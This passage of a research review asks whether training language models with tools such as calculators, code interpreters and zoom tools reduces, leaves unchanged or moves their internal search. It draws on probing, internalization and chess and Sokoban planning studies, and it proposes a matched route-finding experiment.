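Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested directly whether a model represents alternatives it does not use. They trained small language models to find a path through a network of numbered points. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model answered with one correct path, they measured how much information its activations contained, before the answer, about the other correct path and about the decoy.

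They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To make the calculation manageable, they compressed the activations and the paths into short codes. For short paths, the activations contained 6.3 to 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.8. The researchers trained one model to predict the next token and another to predict several tokens at once. At both path lengths, the more accurate model had the higher ratio.

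This supports the first mark in a task that resembles route planning. It does not show that the models compared the two correct paths, and both were equally good answers, so the task did not require ranking them. A network that marked every point between the start and the goal might give a similar result. The measurement is also correlational, because the researchers did not test whether altering the unused path in the activations changed the answer.

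### Combining several calls

The train-ticket question needs a sequence of calls, but the model does not have to plan the sequence in advance. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares two ways of planning in writing, using models that answered questions by retrieving and combining data. The models either planned one call at a time or planned the whole sequence first and revised it only when necessary. Planning one call at a time was not consistently more accurate, even when the tasks had more steps or the tools were less reliable. Planning the whole sequence first used far fewer tokens.

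If a model does equally well with either method, planning far ahead probably doesn't help much on these tasks. That fits the explanation by habit, but it does not rule out internal search. A model that writes only its next call could have considered later calls in its activations, just as Claude considered a rhyme before writing the line. Also, the result applies to well-defined questions, and according to the paper, planning one step at a time may be better when the model has to explore.

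Written plans may leave only a brief trace in a model's activations. In a study of simulated household tasks, *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) reports that a measure of this trace fell about fourfold between the first action after the plan and the second. The drop was similar for plans of three or four actions and plans of six to eight. One explanation is that the model does not keep the full plan in its activations and has to go back to the text for the next step. That would help developers who want to read a model's plans. But the measure covers only the written plan, and the model could also form expectations that it never wrote down.

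There is some evidence that language models represent actions before taking them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that predicted the next actions of GPT-OSS-20B from its activations. One probe was correct in 41.5 percent of cases before the model reasoned in text and 66.5 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four possible actions. Probes also did better than chance on short sequences of actions. For longer sequences, activations from before the reasoning were more informative than those from after it, which suggests that the model formed a rough plan early and that its reasoning then focused on the next step.

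These probes decode the actions the model later took. They do not show that the model represented other sequences, compared them or chose one by how well it served a goal. A habit that reliably leads from one action to the next would also make short sequences predictable. The actions were not calls to calculators or code interpreters.

A brief literature search found no study showing structure comparable to the Sokoban agent's for sequences of tool calls. The tool-call vector works during long tasks, but it controls only whether the next step is a call, so such a study would have to show more than that. Premise 4 therefore has less direct support for the third decision than for the others.

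There is still some reason to expect less internal planning with narrow tools than in Sokoban. A mistaken multiplication does not block any later move, and the model can read the result and try again, so trial and error in the text is a reasonable substitute for looking ahead. Tools that send messages or spend money are more like Sokoban, because a bad early action can rule out a good result.

But a network with a calculator or interpreter must also choose what to compute, as in the puzzle of making 72. Any internal search for that choice would be over what to write in a single call. The experiments on whether a model calls a tool, and which one, did not test for this kind of search.

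## What training with tools leaves in the network

Premise 2 is that tools take over computation that a network would otherwise learn to do itself. It holds only if the trained network lacks an ability it would have learned without the tool. This can be false even for a model that calls its tools all the time. A model that sends 25 × 3 to a calculator offloads the multiplication while answering, but its weights may still hold everything needed to get 75.

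A researcher can measure offloading in a finished model by taking the tools away and seeing how far the score falls. Measuring what a tool displaced in training requires training two copies of a network, one with the tool and one without, and testing both without tools. If the tool displaced learning, the copy that trained with it should do worse, though the ability it lacks may not involve search.

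### Taking tools away from a finished model

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested models on a puzzle in which the amount of routine computation can grow while the idea behind the solution stays the same. The puzzle has a hidden formula with many terms. Each term has its own switch and uses three of 12 variables. A term equals 1 only if its switch is on and all three of its variables are 1. The formula's output *y* is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

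The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and has to name the three variables in the next term. In every example the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off, so

*y* = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*₍g₎ + *t*₍g+1₎) mod 2

A solver can calculate the known terms for each example and remove their contribution from *y*, which leaves the value of the new term. The three variables must equal 1 in every example where the new term does, and this usually rules out all the other variables. There are 220 sets of three variables, so a guess is right less than 0.5 percent of the time.

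The researchers gave this puzzle to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both set to high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to run code.

| Known terms (*g*) | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, code | Sol, no code | Sol, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |

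Four more of Sol's attempts at 255 terms ended in server errors. Even if these count as failures, Sol solved 88 percent with code and 1 percent without it.

A further experiment shows that the benefit comes from running the code, not from writing it. Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, solve a puzzle with 31 known terms by writing and running a program. They then told the models that they could no longer run code and gave them examples for the next term. The successful program and its output stayed in the input, and each model could revise its answer three times. The smaller model was right in 0.2 percent of 500 trials at first and in none after its revisions. The larger model stayed at 0.4 percent, no better than guessing.

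The interpreter took over work that Sol could do in writing when there were 15 known terms, but with 255 it supplied answers that Sol almost never reached alone. Only the 15-term case is displacement, so a large gain from a tool is poor evidence for premise 2.

Most of the offloaded work was also narrow computation. A program could find the last three variables through a small search, testing all 220 sets, but it could equally use the process of elimination. Both large models had finished training before the experiment began, so the experiment cannot show what they would have learned without code interpreters.

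### Training with and without a zoom tool

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested premise 2 more directly in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two models that answer questions about pictures, and gave them a tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture. Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) had no earlier training with this tool, but Qwen3-VL (8 billion) did. The training set had about 15,000 questions, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

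The researchers tested each model at 21 points in training, both with the tool and without it. If *A*(*t*) is accuracy with the tool after *t* steps and *B*(*t*) is tool-free accuracy, the tool's advantage is *G*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*), and the improvement with the tool splits into two parts:

*A*(*t*) − *A*(0) = [*B*(*t*) − *B*(0)] + [*G*(*t*) − *G*(0)]

Suppose training raises accuracy from 50 to 65 percent with the tool and from 45 to 57 percent without it. Then 12 of the 15 points gained with the tool also appear without it, and the other 3 come from the tool's advantage growing from 5 points to 8.

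Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over the whole of training, ignoring whether a change was up or down. The change in the tool's advantage made up 30 percent of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL. In Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank because tool-free accuracy rose faster than accuracy with the tool, so the 22 percent is not the tool's share of the improvement.

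They also separated the wrong answers that tool access corrected from the right answers it spoiled. Tool access can spoil an answer when the model zooms in on the wrong place, or when the tool's description in the input is enough to distract it. Training steadily reduced such errors. The number of answers corrected by zooming levelled off in one model and fell in the other, partly because the models got fewer questions wrong to begin with.

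Tool-free accuracy might have risen more without the tool, so a rise alone does not refute premise 2. The researchers therefore repeated the training without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL's tool-free accuracy was 0.644 after training without the tool and 0.636 after training with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 0.678 and 0.681. Across the 21 tests, the two versions of each model differed by an average of just under 2 percentage points.

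This test found almost no sign that the tool had displaced the models' own ability to interpret pictures. But both models had learned to do this before they were given the tool, and the part of each network that encodes the image stayed fixed throughout. The tool could therefore only have made them lose the ability or stopped them from improving further.

The same applies to arithmetic in most language models. For example, the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Pythia came from training on ordinary text. If developers add a calculator after such training, it is too late to stop the model from learning those heuristics. At most, the calculator might prevent improvements that later training would have brought, such as greater reliability on long calculations.

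### Whether the network absorbs the tool's work

Training with a tool might even have the opposite effect to the one premise 2 describes and teach the network to do the tool's job, which is called internalization. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Tool-to-Self* by training Qwen2.5-VL four times with visual tools and four times without, using the same data and starting point. The model with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak score, 0.76 against 0.72, but then declined, while the model without tools kept improving.

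The tool's advantage over tool-free answering peaked at 0.064 after 125 steps and then fell to 0.036. Cui and colleagues suggest that the network may have absorbed part of what the tools contributed, though they call this an assumption. General practice could also explain the decline, since the model that never had tools also got better at answering without them. The shrinking advantage therefore does not by itself show that the network absorbed anything from the tools.

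To isolate the effect of the tools, the researchers took questions that the original model got wrong alone but right when it saw a tool's output. Their internalization rate is the fraction of these questions that the network trained with tools could later answer without them, but the network trained without tools still got wrong. When the model's picture contained the necessary detail, the rate peaked at about 0.19 and fell to 0.14 by the end of training. When shrinking the picture had destroyed the detail, the rate stayed near 0.02. It rose almost to the level of the other questions when the researchers supplied those pictures at a higher resolution.

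This measure counts the questions that one network solved and the other missed, but not the reverse. Two networks with equal accuracy will usually succeed on somewhat different questions. If each solved 14 of 100 questions that the other missed, the rate would be 0.14, although neither knew more than the other. The figure of 0.02 does not settle whether this explains the 0.14, because neither network can answer a question when the detail is missing, so their results can differ little. Some of the 0.14 may be real internalization, but the near-equal scores in the zoom experiment suggest that ordinary training with tools has a small net effect.

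The distinction between missing information and missing computation is still useful for narrow tools. A fare lookup returns a price that a network could not derive from the question, however much it was trained. A calculator's result, like that of most short programs, depends only on its input, so a network could in principle learn to compute it, within the limits of its size.

### Training a network to do without its tools

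Some developers want internalization because every tool call takes time and makes the system depend on outside software. Cui and colleagues designed a method for it. Over the first 500 of 600 rounds of training, they gradually lowered the chance that the model would see the result of a tool call. When the result was hidden, the model had to predict it and continue from there. The tool still ran in the background, and the model earned extra reward if its prediction matched the real output. The method therefore trains the network to learn tool output, which is usually masked during training.

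The internalization rate rose to 0.42, three times the rate for ordinary training with tools. Without an earlier stage that taught the model to predict tool results, the rate was only 0.18. The finished model often still writes a tool request and then supplies the result itself, so some of the work has moved into its written text rather than its activations.

In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL to use tools that locate objects in a picture, trace their outlines, estimate their distance and determine which way they face. They collected its successful attempts and had a model rewrite each one as a description that leads from the picture to the answer without mentioning any tool. They then trained Qwen3-VL on both versions. On 516 multiple-choice questions, its score without tools rose from 35.3 to 72.7 percent, and it scored 91.3 percent with tools.

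Larger networks learned to do more without tools. Two bigger models trained the same way scored 75.0 and 76.3 percent without them, while all three models scored between 91.3 and 91.9 percent with them. This fits the earlier suggestion that tools reduce the demand for space in the weights, because size mattered mainly when the network had to do the tools' work itself.

In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) also aimed at internalization, but they never trained the network on tool outputs. They trained small language models to solve mathematics problems with Python and penalized tool calls in correct answers to easy problems. A problem counted as easy if the model solved it in more than a fifth of its attempts. On a test of school-level word problems, their 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, and its accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.8 percent. With tools disabled,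 their method beat ordinary training with tools by 4.8 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

That lead is between one and two problems, though the score is an average over 16 attempts at each. The way Fang and Sun disabled the tools also matters. The model still saw instructions for using Python, and if it tried to run a program, it received a message that its budget was exhausted. Ma and colleagues found that describing a tool while forbidding its use lowered accuracy by 5.8 points in one of their models and 13.0 in the other, compared with not mentioning the tool. A model used to calling Python may lose points here because it keeps trying to, even if it could have done the algebra itself. The penalty may therefore have changed how often the model tries to call Python more than how well it can solve problems without it.

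A result from Cui and colleagues is consistent with this. When they replaced their gradual withdrawal of tools with a penalty for each call, the internalization rate was only 0.13, about the same as for training that did nothing to encourage internalization. Their tools and tasks were visual, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

| Training | Trained for internalization on purpose? | Result without tools |
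|---|---|---|
| Zoom tool, reward for answers only (Ma and colleagues) | No | 0.636 and 0.681, against 0.644 and 0.678 after training without the tool |
| Visual tools, ordinary training (Cui and colleagues) | No | Internalization rate of 0.14 |
| Visual tools, gradually withdrawn (Cui and colleagues) | Yes | Internalization rate of 0.42 |
| Spatial tools, attempts rewritten without tools (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes | 72.7 percent, up from 35.3 before training |
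| Python, with a penalty on calls (Fang and Sun) | Yes | 4.8 points above ordinary training with tools on AIME 2024 |

The large effects come from training the network to reproduce what its tools found, so premise 2 depends on the developer's choices as well as on the tool. A company that uses tools in training only to build a faster model that works without them would be adding computation to the network.

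### Evidence that tools do displace learning

One comparison in Zhou and colleagues' work supports premise 2. When they trained the network only on attempts that used tools, it scored 89.0 percent with tools but 42.2 percent without. Networks trained without tools had higher tool-free scores, with 52.7 percent for one that learned to give only final answers and 45.0 percent for one that learned to write out its reasoning before answering.

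This comparison isolates the effect of tool access less well than the zoom experiment, because the networks were also trained to give different kinds of response. Without tools, the network trained on tool use wrote about 6,000 tokens per question, while the network trained only to answer wrote 19. The unfamiliar format may have hurt the tool-trained network's performance. Still, all its scores without tools were above the original model's 35.3 percent, so the tools may have slowed the growth of tool-free ability but did not reverse it.

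Stronger evidence comes from language models trained from the start with an external store of facts. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues marked factual values in the training text, such as a person's date of birth, and placed them in a database. The model learned to look up each value with a query, and the researchers masked the values in the loss so that the model was not trained to predict them. The resulting models performed competitively with much larger ones on standard tests, and editing the database could change a fact without retraining the network.

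Here the network gets the tool before it has learned the facts, and the mask removes the reward for learning them. These conditions are the most favorable to premise 2. A developer could treat arithmetic the same way by inserting calculator calls throughout the original training text and masking every result. The network would then probably be worse at mental arithmetic than one trained on the unaltered text. But recalling a birth date or adding numbers doesn't involve comparing candidates, so this kind of displacement would satisfy premise 2 without removing any search.

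Tools can also weaken a model's reasoning without any change to its weights. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared models with and without a code interpreter on competition mathematics problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. The interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the reasoning behind the answers got worse. Models treated a program's output as a substitute for an argument, and their mistakes shifted from arithmetic to logic and unjustified assumptions.

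A model that writes a poor proof when it has Python may write a good one without it, so those solutions alone don't show that tools damaged the model's ability to reason. The finding is about offloading at run time, and the effect could disappear when the tool is removed. It could become permanent if developers then trained the model on such solutions and rewarded correct final answers regardless of the quality of the argument.

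### Where learning goes once routine steps are reliable

If a tool handles routine calculation, training may concentrate on whatever still causes wrong answers. This could favour internal search, as the earlier ten-step word problem showed. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift in models whose calculation became reliable through practice.

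They divided the words a model writes into planning and execution. To identify planning, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that occurred in the most solutions. Phrases such as "let's try a different approach" were kept because they are useful for many problems. Everything else, including calculations and substitutions, counted as execution.

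In the first phase of reinforcement learning, the models quickly became more confident in the words they used to carry out routine steps. A single slip can ruin a solution, so there was much to gain from getting these steps right. In the second phase, the models used a wider variety of planning phrases, their solutions became longer and their accuracy kept rising. The variety of the routine steps that followed each planning phrase hardly changed. The two phases overlapped, and the first was short or absent in some of the stronger models.

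Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the models' failures by cause. During training, planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors did not fall at all. The researchers suggest that the model may have become more careful at calculation without benefiting from it, because a bad plan gives a wrong answer even when it is carried out correctly.

If planning limits a model, rewarding planning more strongly should help. The researchers tested this by increasing the credit that planning phrases received in successful attempts and reducing the penalty they received in unsuccessful ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then scored 73.1 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 68.5 percent after ordinary training. Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker at mathematics, fell from 8.9 to 8.3 percent on the same problems and had mixed results on others.

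A calculator might bring the second phase forward, because it makes some routine steps reliable from the start of training. This is an extrapolation, since the models in these experiments trained mostly or entirely without tools, and the researchers mention tool use only as a subject for future work. The evidence also comes from what the models wrote. A model that writes "let's try a different approach" more often may be searching in its visible text, or it may have learned a heuristic for when to write the phrase. The researchers did not look for candidates or scores in the activations, so the shift from calculation to strategy does not show that internal search increased.

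Training also does not always improve a model's strategy when there is room for improvement. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after it was trained with the zoom tool. In 100 such failures the model had not used the tool, though it should have in 82 of them. In 99 others it did zoom, but it chose the wrong region in 52 and misread the right one in 37. Many of these were errors in deciding whether and where to look, the kind of decision premise 4 concerns. Rewarding correct answers had not removed these errors, and adding a bonus for using the tool mainly changed how often the model called it.

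### A chess network trained on the results of a search

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, can be used to test the original argument about hard-coded optimization. It pairs a neural network with a tree search written by programmers, and Hubinger and colleagues expected a network in that arrangement to gain less from searching internally.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without the search program and found that it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. When the researchers replaced a square's activations with those from a slightly different position, the effect on the network's choice was unusually large for squares involved in future moves. They also found parts of the network that carry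 information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network identified a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

A follow-up by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. It also found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. Together, the two studies are good evidence for two of the four marks of internal search, alternatives and a causal effect on the output. The evidence for a score that decides between the alternatives is weaker, as it is for the Sokoban agent.

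So a hard-coded search program did not prevent look-ahead from developing in the network beside it. This does not show that such programs have no effect, since a network trained without one might have learned to look further ahead. But Leela's network also differs from a language model with a calculator in how it learns. During training, the search program examines a position and divides its effort among the possible moves. The network then learns to predict that division. If π(*a*) is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that the network gives to the move, this part of the loss is

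*L* = − Σₐ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

The loss is smallest when the network's prediction *p*, made from the position alone, equals the search result π. Heuristics can make this prediction partly accurate. When the best move depends on a sacrifice that brings an advantage two turns later, the network can predict the result better by working out some of what the search would find. Training on search results therefore gives the network a direct incentive to look ahead.

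An ordinary tool call creates no such incentive, because the developer usually excludes the tool's result from the loss. A language model can use a solver's answer without being able to predict it. If the developer instead trains the network to produce the answer without the solver, as in the methods for internalizing visual tools, the network has much the same incentive as Leela's.

What a network learns from predicting a tool's output depends on what the tool computes. Training it to predict a calculator's results rewards better arithmetic, which the networks studied so far do without search. A code interpreter also runs programs that search, so training a network to predict everything the interpreter returns will sometimes include training it to predict the result of a search.

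## What evidence would settle the question

Existing studies each cover part of the question. Some compare only the scores of networks trained with and without a tool. Others look for plans inside networks but don't vary the tools. To settle the question, researchers would have to train networks with and without a tool and look for plans inside both.

### Four hypotheses

Training with a tool could affect internal search in four ways.

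- Tools reduce it. A code interpreter compares the options, so the network gains little by learning to compare them.
- Tools leave it unchanged. A calculator supplies correct products, and the network searches as much as it would have anyway.
- Tools increase it. Reliable arithmetic makes it more worthwhile to compare plans carefully.
- Tools move it. The network stops comparing answers to the problem and starts comparing calls it could make.

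A solver might reduce internal search while a calculator increases it, so an experiment with only one tool could mislead. Researchers can also easily mistake a change in what the network searches over for a reduction in search. If they look only for answers that the network compares, both will appear as a decline.

### A matched experiment

The following design is a proposal, not a published study. The most similar existing experiment is the crop-and-zoom experiment by Ma and colleagues, who scored their models with and without the tool throughout training but did not test for search.

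The task is to find the cheapest route across a small map. Each road has a length and a price per kilometre, so the network has to multiply them to find the road's cost. Suppose the route through town B costs 17 × 23 + 14 × 31 = 825 and the route through town C costs 19 × 21 + 16 × 26 = 815. The first road to B costs less than the first road to C (391 against 399), but the whole route through C is cheaper, so always taking the cheapest next road would fail here.

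Researchers would train four groups of small networks on the same maps:

1. One group has no tool.
2. One has a calculator that evaluates a single expression per call.
3. One has a code interpreter, which runs whatever program the network writes.
4. One has a solver, which takes the map and the goal and returns the best route.

The solver is included because the original argument was about programs that search. If even a solver doesn't reduce internal search, there is little reason to expect that a calculator would.

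The networks should start from random weights, because a model trained on ordinary text may have learned both arithmetic and search before it is given a tool. Each group needs perhaps ten networks with different starting weights, and all groups need the same reward and the same masking of tool results. During training, the networks should write only tool calls and a final answer, because they could otherwise compare routes in their written reasoning. A network with a calculator could still evaluate several routes in successive calls, so researchers should count the routes evaluated in each transcript.

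Tool calls make transcripts longer, so a network with tools trains on fewer maps than one without tools when both use the same training compute. A second group without tools, trained on that smaller number of maps, would show whether seeing fewer maps affects the results.

The researchers then repeat the experiment with harder maps. Suppose the networks without tools solve 70 percent of six-town maps and those with calculators solve 90 percent. The researchers add towns until the calculator group also solves 70 percent, perhaps at nine towns. Without this adjustment, a calculator might reduce search only because it made the maps easier. But larger maps might encourage search by themselves, so a group without tools must also train on nine-town maps.

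### What to measure

Researchers would test every network with and without its tool. When they remove the tool, they should also delete its description from the input, since the description alone can lower accuracy. They should score multiplication separately and include maps with the price of each road already calculated. If a network trained with a calculator fails on ordinary maps but does well on these, its problem is arithmetic rather than choosing routes.

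Researchers should next use probes to test for rejected routes and their scores as well as the chosen route. With the tool available, they should train a separate set of probes to test for calls the network evaluates but does not make.

The interventions then test whether these representations affect the network's choices. If raising the score of the rejected route through B makes the network head for B, the score affects which route it chooses. Raising the score of a rejected call should likewise make the network write that call. Random changes of the same size should have much less effect.

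Later work on a Sokoban-playing network suggests what success would look like. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the network chooses between routes for a box. On a level with two equally good routes, the network at first represented both with similar strength, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. This is closer to a comparison of scored candidates than what earlier Sokoban work found, since that work had not isolated a score.

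If a network performs better with extra internal computation, that is a further clue that it searches internally. To test this, the proposed networks should be able to run the same layers a variable number of times before they write anything. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a Sokoban network's solve rate improved by 4.7 percent when they fed it the first observation ten times before it moved. Bush and colleagues found that this kind of benefit appeared at the same stage of training as the internal plans. It is only a clue, because extra rounds could also help a network refine an answer without comparing alternatives.

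Finally, researchers would train the networks on requests for the route with either the lowest price or the fewest roads, then test them on requests for the shortest route. They would measure how many examples each network needs before it does this well. A network that searches for whatever goal the request names should need few, while one that relies on rules of thumb suited to prices may need many.

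However, slow adaptation would be weak evidence against search, because a network can evidently search without storing a complete objective in one place where a new instruction could replace it. The Sokoban network's training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of its route representations did not reflect route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

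The table gives the predictions for a network trained with a tool, compared with one trained without it on the same maps.

| Measurement | Tools reduce search | Tools leave it unchanged | Tools increase it | Tools move it to the choice of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy on priced maps | Lower, or the same if heuristics make up for it | About the same, unless heuristics differ | Probably higher | Probably lower |
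| Plans that probes can decode | Fewer rejected routes and scores | As many | More, or with more accurate scores | Fewer rejected routes, more rejected calls |
| Raising the score of a rejected option | Changes the route less often | Changes it as often | Changes it more often | Changes the route less often and the call more often |
| Extra internal computation | Helps less | Helps as much | Helps more | Helps less with routes and more with calls |
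| A new goal | Needs more examples | Needs as many | Needs fewer | Needs more without the tool and fewer with it |

No single row is decisive. A consistent pattern across the middle three rows, where researchers examine the computation most directly, would be the most informative result.

To conclude that tools leave search unchanged, researchers need to say in advance how small a difference they will count as no difference. One natural standard is the variation between networks trained the same way from different starting weights. With only two or three networks per group, that variation could easily hide a real effect.

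### Ability without search

Tool-free accuracy is the easiest of these measurements to make, but it cannot settle the question alone because it doesn't show how a network reaches its answers.

In *Spectral Journey* (2025), transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to predict shortest paths from distances between their internal representations of a graph's edges. A classical search algorithm would instead explore the graph step by step. Two networks could therefore be equally accurate on the priced maps even if only one of them compares routes.

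In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compared trained networks with one whose algorithm was known. They wrote breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from its starting point, directly into the weights of a graph neural network, then trained ordinary networks on the same task. The best trained network scored 99.7 percent, but the trained networks' internal attention patterns barely resembled the hand-built network's at first and then diverged further. Across the experiments, accuracy was not strongly related to how closely a network followed the known algorithm.

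A network might also compare every route on a map and still choose badly because it multiplies incorrectly. If it had trained with a calculator, its accuracy would collapse without one, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the calculator had displaced search rather than just arithmetic.

### Probes can find unused information

A probe can detect a route that the network does not use, much as Ma and Rui found with rhymes. They suggest that a model may copy information about the rhyme word to the line break merely by attending to it, without any later step using that information.

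*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that predict the results of actions for a planner. Four versions had probe scores within about 0.03 of each other on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their success rates on a simulated pushing task ranged from 49 to 93 percent. The proposed experiment could miss differences this large if it relied on probes alone.

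A probe may find a representation that the network uses but mix it with others that are only correlated with it. Taufeeque and colleagues compared earlier probes with the individual components they had identified as carrying a Sokoban agent's plan. For the agent's own movements, altering the components produced the intended change of action in 53 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the probes. For box movements, the rates were nearly equal, at 86 and 83 percent. When an intervention has little effect, the reason may therefore be that the probe is imprecise rather than that the network doesn't use the plan.

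The earlier experiment also included a control that the route experiment could copy. Erasing the stored information in 37 randomly chosen components that carried plans lowered the solve rate by 41 percent, while erasing it in the 37 components that did not carry plans lowered it by 11 percent. The number of components was the same, so the amount of damage is unlikely to explain the difference.

### A failure to find search

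It is harder to show that a network does not search. The post *Searching for Search* points out that a network may compress its options, for example by storing a candidate as a pointer to several internal concepts instead of as a recognizable sequence of moves. A probe for towns on a route might then find nothing. *visualizing neural network planning* describes a method for decoding the future states a network considers, and predicts that the method will fail on real networks for this reason.

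The search may also have an unfamiliar form. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reconstructs how trained transformers determine whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. Its hypothesis is that each point's representation holds a set of reachable points, and that successive layers merge these sets. Researchers looking for a network that examines one route after another would not find one. It is debatable whether this counts as internal search, since merging the sets does not require scoring each route.

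*Searching for Searching for Search* goes further and argues that the line between search and heuristics is blurred. A network has a limited number of steps before each output, so it can only approximate an unlimited search, using a series of heuristics. The post adds that one could describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". This is a reason to report how many routes a network compares in the route experiment and how strongly their scores affect its choice, since reporting only whether it searches would leave out most of the result.

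A negative result is stronger evidence against search when the method detects a larger share of the networks that do search. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to search or not, and the method falsely reports search in 5 percent of networks that don't search. If it detects 80 percent of the networks that do, a negative result lowers the probability of search from 50 to about 17 percent. If it detects only 30 percent, the probability falls only to about 42 percent. These rates are invented, and researchers would have to measure them for real detection methods.

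### Networks with a planted search

One way to test a method for detecting internal search is to build networks that contain a known search and see whether the method finds it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to create networks whose internal workings are known. Researchers can compile a program directly into the weights, or train an ordinary network while forcing its internal steps to match a chosen explanation.

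Saldyt and Kambhampati's compiled networks are close to what the route experiment needs. They compiled both breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, an algorithm for finding shortest paths. Bellman-Ford is the better test here because it chooses between connections by the total distance so far. Their breadth-first version breaks ties by the number assigned to each point, which has nothing to do with a goal, so it may not meet the definition of search despite its name.

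Compiled weights are unusually sparse and tidy, so a method might succeed on them and fail on a trained network. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this with transformers that perform a known computation but have weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained models. Training a compiled network further to make it more realistic is not a reliable alternative. When Saldyt and Kambhampati tried this, the network sometimes drifted from the correct algorithm, depending on the order of the training data.

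Researchers could plant search algorithms from several recent constructions. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) gives explicit weights that make a transformer reproduce several search strategies. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for a randomized depth-first search, which follows one branch of a tree to its end before trying another. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies depth-first search in a model's chain of thought. In the first and last of these works, the record of visited points is in the text, so much of the search is external under the definition used here. Such networks are still useful for checking whether a method can distinguish a search in the transcript from one in the activations.

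The checks also need networks that perform well without search. *Pando* (2026) provides suitable ones by training language models to follow known decision trees, which reach a yes-or-no answer through a fixed series of questions. A decision tree is a heuristic, so any method that detects search in these models has given a false alarm. *Pando* itself tests whether interpretability methods help to predict a model's decisions. It acknowledges that the setting is artificial, but argues that a method that does poorly in such an easy case is unlikely to work in a harder one.

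Passing these tests would not prove that a method works on every network. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a short talk on work in progress, Garriga-Alonso proposed embedding known rewards in toy models and testing whether probes could recover them. He found it very easy to see how his first toy models planned, and came to regard them as unrealistic. The planted networks should therefore include some whose candidates are compressed or spread over many components.

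### A small testbed for choosing a calculator

To test the hypothesis that search moves to the choice of calls, researchers need a setting in which the model has a real choice about whether to call a tool. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, provide a simple one. They generated 6,000 arithmetic problems and told a small language model to solve each one directly or write a call to a calculator. They told it to prefer direct solutions unless there was a risk of error.

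The small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that called the calculator in only 7.2 percent of its answers. The student called the calculator for nearly every problem after one training method, and became more accurate than its teacher. It called the calculator less often and was considerably less accurate when trained with methods that compared the two models token by token.

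The first method compares whole answers, which favours openings after which student and teacher agree. In effect, the student learns from an altered teacher that begins an answer in way *v* with probability

*q*(*v*) ∝ *p*(*v*) e^(−*D*(*v*))

where *p*(*v*) is the real teacher's probability and *D*(*v*) measures how much the two models disagree about the rest of the answer. A call has little room for disagreement because it just copies the expression from the problem. Suppose *D* is 0 after the start of a call and 5 after the start of a direct solution. A teacher that calls the calculator with probability 0.072 then becomes an altered teacher that calls it with probability 0.92.

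The training method therefore produced the student's habit, and the student did not need to compare the two options. Frequent or sensible calls are thus not enough to show that search has moved. For the same reason, the groups in the route experiment must share a training method.

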